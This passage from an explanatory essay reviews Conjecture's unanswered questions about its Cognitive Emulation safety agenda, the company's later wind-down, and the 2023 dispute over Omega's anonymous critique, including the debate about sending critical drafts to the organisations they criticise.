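| Forecasting future capabilities | Unanswered | Conjecture, July 2023 (restatement) | A promise of guarantees, without a method |
| Retargeting | Partly answered | Conjecture, July 2023 | Users can edit the steps a CoEm follows; nothing on how retargetable humans are |
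| Competitiveness and global coordination | Answered | Leahy and Alfour, December 2024 | The plan assumes that nobody goes straight for superintelligence |
| Number of researchers and their share of time | Unanswered | None | Nothing |
| Cognitive architectures, and why they would be human-like | Partly answered | Conjecture, July 2023; Leahy and Alfour, December 2024 | Separate components with specified links; no account of human cognition |

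Some of these verdicts are generous. Aviation and nuclear power are good examples of dangerous technology made safe, but Wei Dai's objection was about human institutions, not machines. Engineers can predict a turbine blade's failure much more accurately than anyone can predict a company's behavior.

Conjecture's silence about staffing is odd, because an answer would have revealed almost nothing sensitive. LinkedIn listed at least 22 employees in mid-2023 but didn't show how many worked on CoEm. The former intern had been told on arrival that Conjecture was pursuing the CoEm agenda, but much of the company's effort seemed to him to go into a broader campaign to change how people think about AI development.

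Forecasting is the more serious gap, since without it developers cannot bound a system in advance.

### Who stops the race

Conjecture answered the question about competitiveness by changing the plan. In February 2023, CoEms were supposed to help end the acute risk before anyone deployed the first AGI. By December 2024, Leahy and Alfour wrote that their roadmap "assumes of course" that humanity chooses not to go straight for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and they referred readers to a separate policy plan for how that might happen. The former intern had described the same assumption, writing that CoEm didn't need to be as fast or cheap as its rivals because it presupposed international rules strong enough to keep unsafe competitors from being built.

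This position is coherent, and more plausible than hoping to win a race with a slower method. But it means CoEm is no longer a plan for ending the race. Governments would have to stop the race, and CoEms would be something useful to build afterwards.

Governments have not stopped companies from building much of what Conjecture wanted to avoid. The strongest public systems of late 2026, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, are large trained networks that often work as autonomous agents, sometimes in big teams. Their success shows how capable a CoEm would have to be to compete without legal protection. It doesn't show whether a CoEm could be that capable, because nobody has published a working one to compare.

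No one has managed to take the Magic out of such networks after training, either. This fits Leahy and Alfour's pessimism about reverse engineering. It is a problem for any CoEm that includes an ordinary language model, but it isn't a test of the CoEm approach itself, because CoEm's developers would try to start with parts they understand.

### Conjecture after Leahy

In March 2026 Leahy, Conjecture's chief executive, published a retrospective announcing that the company was winding down. He left for ControlAI, a nonprofit he had previously advised. He is now its US Executive Director and works on policy, according to *Connor Leahy*, a profile on ControlAI's website. Since mid-2025 ControlAI has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and their staff on the extinction risk from superintelligent AI and the case for a worldwide ban on developing it.

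Leahy is therefore working on the condition that the roadmap assumed, while CoEm no longer has the company that proposed it. Conjecture never responded to the list of questions by releasing the "neural debuggers" it said it had built for examining networks, or the results of its experiments in deliberate teaching. Its introduction to Cognitive Emulation was still online in August 2026 and still included the sentence "we are building Cognitive Emulation".

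## The dispute over fair criticism, June 2023 and after

Conjecture faced much less friendly scrutiny on 12 June 2023, three months after the ten questions, when two anonymous authors using the name Omega published *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*. The post was part of a series on organisations with more than $10 million a year in funding. It appeared on LessWrong and on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. One author was a technical AI safety researcher with more than four years' experience, and the other was a non-technical member of the community. They thought signing their names would be professionally unwise.

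Orpheus16 and NicholasKees had asked for the details they would need to evaluate CoEm. Omega evaluated Conjecture as a whole, advising people to prefer jobs at most other AI safety organisations and funders to give the company no more money until it had dealt with Omega's main concerns.

Omega rated most of Conjecture's published research as low quality. They doubted that all of it together would meet the standard for a workshop paper, which is lower than for a full conference paper. They had less to say about CoEm because so little was public. It seemed "incredibly ambitious" to them, and they doubted that anyone could make it work. They noted that readers had asked for a concrete research path and the strategic assumptions behind the agenda, and that Conjecture had not responded. They suggested that Conjecture publish more technical detail unless it had a specific hazard in mind, in which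 case it could share the detail with a few trusted researchers.

Omega also criticised Conjecture's leadership, partly on the word of people they did not name. Conjecture disputed this.

### Conjecture asks for questions

Omega had sent Conjecture a draft and printed the company's full reply with the post. Conjecture's executives called the draft "a hit piece, whether intentional or not". They said it contained inaccuracies, attacked strategies the company had already abandoned and described private conversations too vaguely for anyone to answer. They wanted Omega to rewrite it as a Q&A, asking about the company's plans before forming an opinion, or at least to make it more balanced. They offered to help create a questionnaire for all AI organisations and to debate anyone in public. On 16 June Conjecture posted the debate offer separately on LessWrong.

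But Conjecture already had a list of questions from Orpheus16 and NicholasKees, who had done almost exactly what the executives were now recommending. Leahy had planned to answer them within a "couple of weeks," a period that had ended long before. An eleventh question from Omega seems unlikely to have fared better.

Conjecture had reasons to feel unfairly treated. In August 2022 it had discussed its strategy in a shared Slack channel with the FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund financed by Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, and about 15 people who helped choose the fund's grants. It considered this a deeper audit than almost any other AI safety organisation had been through, and offered to publish the whole discussion if the other participants agreed. It believed much of Omega's material had leaked from that channel. Conjecture had also turned down some private debates because the other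 person wouldn't go on the record, and thought this might have given it a reputation for avoiding criticism. Its infohazard policy also limited what staff could publish.

The audit doesn't help much with CoEm, though, because it took place six months before Conjecture announced the plan. Debates are also a poor substitute for written answers. Nobody needs a debate to find out how many researchers work on a project, and anonymous critics can hardly debate in public.

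Omega wouldn't rewrite the post as a Q&A and said they had no time for a debate. They replied that more than 90% of the post came from public information and their own impressions. But they made the tone more neutral, especially about Leahy, and removed a reference to one conversation and some figures on Conjecture's growth plans. By 16 June they had also added specific questions that other readers had raised about CoEm and made the job advice more precise. They could now imagine Conjecture being the best option for a few people who were excited by CoEm, could work with little mentorship and were confident of resisting any pressure to make AI more capable.

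The two sides made no progress on CoEm itself. Conjecture complained that the post didn't engage with its current direction, and Omega answered that there was little public information to engage with. Both were right, but only Conjecture could release more information.

### Judging research that mostly fails

The best discussion of the post took place in the comments, between Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, who posts as mariushobbhahn, and Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind. Neither had helped write the post.

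Hobbhahn had doubts about CoEm but thought Omega far too confident. He understood Conjecture's earlier work as hits-based research, which accepts many failures in the hope of a few large successes. Every two weeks or so, the company had started a new research sprint, written up preliminary results and moved on if they weren't promising. Hobbhahn argued that it was wrong to criticise such a lab for its early output, since "you don't find a lot until you hit", and that doing so would push researchers towards small, safe projects.

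Shah asked how funders were then supposed to decide anything. He argued that anyone can call their research hits-based, and funders surely don't have to pay everyone who does. He said Conjecture's defenders should give reasons to expect a hit from this team in particular.

Hobbhahn replied that funders should look mainly at the people and their process. If he were deciding whether to give Shah's own team $10 million, he said, he would look at its past results, but much of his judgement would depend on whether he trusted Shah to find good research directions in future. He conceded that Conjecture's output had not been very impressive, but he thought the company had reacted well to disappointment by working faster and looking for hits. He also knew independent researchers who had changed direction because of its preliminary interpretability work. Shah welcomed this as the kind of positive case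 he had asked for.

A made-up example helps show how much they disagreed. Suppose each project has a 5% chance of a major success at a good lab and a 1% chance at a weak one. After ten projects, the good lab has a 60% chance of having had no major success and the weak lab a 90% chance, so ten failures are only 1.5 times as likely at the weak lab. After sixty projects, the chances are about 5% and 55%, so sixty failures are about 12 times as likely at the weak lab. Hobbhahn is right about the first few months, but at one project every two weeks, sixty projects take a little over two years, and by then Shah's question is hard to avoid.

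Omega asked Hobbhahn when he would expect to see results, given that $10 million and a team of twenty seemed a lot for speculation. Hobbhahn didn't name a date, but said that only about eight people had worked on the public research. Omega also argued that a failed project can still be useful if researchers document it well enough to keep others from repeating it, so outsiders can learn something about a lab's process from its failures. This seems a fair test, and Omega thought Conjecture's early posts mostly failed it.

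CoEm is harder to judge in this way because it is a single large bet. One reader of the February proposal had lowered their expectations of Conjecture for this reason. The reader argued that a small organisation is most useful when others can build on its components, as they could with the interpretability work, whereas CoEm would matter only if Conjecture were extraordinarily successful. Another reader liked the gamble because most fields neglect ideas that will probably fail but could achieve a great deal. Outsiders have no series of results to count, so they have to judge the plan by its reasoning and early experiments, which were the subject of the March questions.

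### Advice for and against

Hobbhahn also objected to Omega's advice not to work at Conjecture. He had himself advised people against particular organisations, but only in private and with their circumstances in mind. He thought a public post needed much stronger evidence because it reaches many people who know much less about the subject.

Shah asked whether Hobbhahn would demand the same evidence from someone who publicly recommended a lab. He saw some reason to go easier on recommendations, because people rarely start new things and need encouragement, and because praise is good for a community's motivation. But he thought it mattered more that an organisation will always recommend itself and correct mistakes in criticism of it, while nobody has much incentive to correct mistakes in praise. He concluded that readers who want to hear both sides should ask for less evidence from critics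 than from admirers. In practice, he said, people ask for almost none from admirers, and nobody would have called it irresponsible to write, without giving any details, that Conjecture was a great place doing great work.

This moved Hobbhahn, in his words, from "this was unjustified" to "they should have used different wording". He now agreed that Omega's advice had been appropriate and that advice against an organisation shouldn't have to meet a higher standard than advice in favour. He still wanted both kinds to come with caveats, and would have preferred Omega to say, for example, that there were better places to work.

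Shah's argument is strong when an organisation can correct its critics. Conjecture could have answered a claim about its published research by pointing to the research. It had no similar way to answer an unnamed person's account of a conversation it couldn't identify, and the case for a lower standard mostly fails for claims like that. Omega acknowledged the difficulty and said their sources had asked for confidentiality.

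Another forum member later raised a different problem when discussing Shah's argument. Readers already know that people praise freely and criticise reluctantly, so they discount praise and take criticism more seriously. Lowering the standard for critics as well might correct for the same bias twice.

In the links collected beneath Conjecture's proposal, Omega's post has 150 points on the Effective Altruism Forum and 12 on LessWrong, while the March questions have 19 and 51 respectively. Perhaps Effective Altruism Forum readers found advice about jobs and donations more useful, while LessWrong readers had more use for technical questions.

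Writing criticism also took time and effort. Three people spent a few hours on the ten questions, while *Omega's Shortform* describes a post that took many weekends, followed by several hours of answering comments. The non-technical author found the reaction painful, thought people might have been gentler if the critics had not been anonymous, and regretted not explaining why they were writing the series. One reader who strongly disagreed with the critiques still offered to help with the next one, saying the field needed more of them. Another felt that ordinary forum users could not properly judge the personal matters.

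### Should critics send drafts?

Omega had sent Conjecture the draft before publishing it, a practice that people were already arguing about. Kaufman (2023) had recommended it that March in *Run Posts By Orgs*. He argued that an organisation that learns of a critical post only when it appears must either put other work aside to answer, perhaps over a weekend, or answer late, when many readers have already lowered their opinion of it and won't come back. Outsiders also tend to lack important details. Kaufman thought a week's notice was usually enough, and that critics need not change anything in response. He cited a critic of the Happier Lives Institute, a charity evaluator, who had sent the institute his draft in advance. Its detailed answer came out at the same time as the criticism.

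Kaufman admitted that the practice would prevent a few good posts, since some people write only if they can publish at once. In the comments on *Run Posts By Orgs*, one commenter feared that readers would treat a critic who skipped this step as acting in bad faith. People who have felt mistreated by an organisation may fear retaliation, and may even be afraid to say so. Someone at FTX who felt deceived by its managers before the exchange collapsed might have said nothing rather than warn them first. Kaufman added an exception for cases like this, which the commenter thought helped a lot.

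Someone else asked whether writers should also send praise to an organisation's biggest critics before publishing it. Kaufman liked the idea in principle but questioned how writers would know whom to ask and whether they could trust a large group of strangers with a draft. The suggestion reflects the same imbalance Shah had noticed.

A forum member later objected that misunderstandings are better resolved in public, an argument taken from Dynomight's *Arguing without warning*. If a critic has misread something, other readers may have too, and they learn more from seeing the correction than from a post that never contained the mistake. The forum member added that an exception for people who would otherwise stay silent doesn't work well, because anyone who uses it looks lazy.

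In *Elizabeth's Quick takes*, Elizabeth reports that she had been wary of the practice but tried it with a post that mentioned many people and organisations. She made 14 approaches, mostly by email. Ten got a reply by the start of the next day, more than half of those within a few hours, though she expected this was faster than usual. This is one writer's experience with one post, but it suggests that waiting need not take long.

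By April 2025 the moderators of the Effective Altruism Forum were encouraging critics to contact their subjects and give them time to prepare an answer. They didn't make this a rule, and they offered to contact an organisation for any critic who found it too hard. They also said that critical comments usually didn't require advance contact. Some forum members thought the practice should apply to criticism of people and organisations but not to disagreement with published ideas. That distinction seems sensible, and it would let people post something like the March questions without contacting anyone first.

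Omega shared its draft with Conjecture, which let readers see Conjecture's side immediately but did little to catch mistakes, because Conjecture refused to go through the post line by line. After publication, one commenter complained that Omega had attributed to Conjecture's post on simulators a claim that does not appear in it. A short list of corrections from Conjecture might have prevented that, even if it objected to everything else.

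Another forum member thought the arrangement was one-sided, because critics did the extra work and organisations got the benefit. In return, the member argued, organisations should answer questions early, before a critic has spent weeks on a polished post. The member wrote that they currently respond quickly to public criticism but can't be relied on to answer questions. Conjecture fits this description well. Its executives wrote a long reply to a hostile draft but gave only a brief promise in response to a friendly list of questions. That gives the next outsider a reason to write a critique instead of a list, although neither got Conjecture to explain how CoEm would work.

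### Confidence, secrecy and deadlines

Omega told Conjecture to state how confident it was in its claims and what evidence it had for them. Hobbhahn then made much the same criticism of Omega. Omega answered that it had separated established facts, observations and opinions into different parts of the post. This helped, but readers still couldn't tell whether "skeptical" about CoEm meant a one-in-three chance of success or one in a thousand. The two estimates would lead to very different advice, since a one-in-three chance of making AI safe would be well worth funding. Readers also couldn't tell how likely Conjecture thought its "core hope" of bounding a system in advance was to succeed.

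Omega also told a LessWrong reader that they would like people to be able to vote on each claim separately. A reader who accepted the criticism of Conjecture's research but rejected the criticism of Leahy could cast only one vote on the whole post. The March list had an advantage here, because Conjecture could have answered any of its numbered questions and left the others.

Secrecy makes all of this harder, but Omega's suggestion of trusted reviewers was a decent way around it. Conjecture's infohazard policy already gave trusted outsiders a say in what it published, and the February proposal thanks external reviewers for their comments, but none of them published an opinion on whether the withheld method was any good. A reviewer could have done that in a paragraph, for instance by saying that the plan named real components and included an experiment that could fail, without describing either.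 Readers would have had to trust the reviewer, and one chosen by Conjecture alone would have persuaded few of its critics.

The draft-sharing advice is careful about dates. Kaufman suggests telling the organisation which day the post will appear and whether it can have another day or two. A guide on the Effective Altruism Forum includes template emails with separate deadlines for comments and for publication, because an open-ended delay can let an organisation block a post without openly objecting. The March questioners could not use publication as a deadline because their list was already public, and nothing happened when Leahy's two weeks passed. They could have announced a date on which they would report which questions Conjecture had answered, declined for safety reasons or ignored. This would have taken very little effort and allowed Conjecture to keep its secrets.

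### Asking everyone the same thing

Conjecture's proposal for a common questionnaire was the most constructive part of its reply, but Omega didn't take it up. If every organisation had to say how many people worked on its main agenda and what result would make it abandon that agenda, readers could compare the answers, and no company could feel singled out. Leaving a question blank when ten other organisations had answered it would also be more embarrassing than ignoring a forum post. But someone would have to maintain the questionnaire and persuade organisations to fill it in, including those with the most to hide.

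The nearest existing thing to a questionnaire that organisations agree to answer may be the "Shallow review", a survey of AI safety research that outsiders compile. The November 2023 and December 2024 editions both link to Conjecture's proposal. The survey makes it easier to find an agenda and compare it with others, but it can't replace such a questionnaire because its compilers depend on what an organisation is willing to make public.

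Comparable answers would have helped with one argument between Omega and Conjecture. Omega thought Conjecture had done far less than OpenAI or Anthropic to intensify the race to build powerful AI. They considered OpenAI extremely harmful and were uncertain about Anthropic, which had added to the race but also produced substantial safety research. They still listed both companies' alignment teams among the better places to work, but generally didn't recommend jobs there that make AI more capable.

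Conjecture objected that these companies were building superintelligence because they wanted to, and that none of their leaders had signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Omega agreed that other labs were concerning but said this didn't resolve their concerns about Conjecture. Omega's job advice is consistent, since a safety team can do good work inside a company that does harm overall. It is harder to judge whether the team does enough good to justify helping such a company, and readers would need the same facts about every employer to do so.
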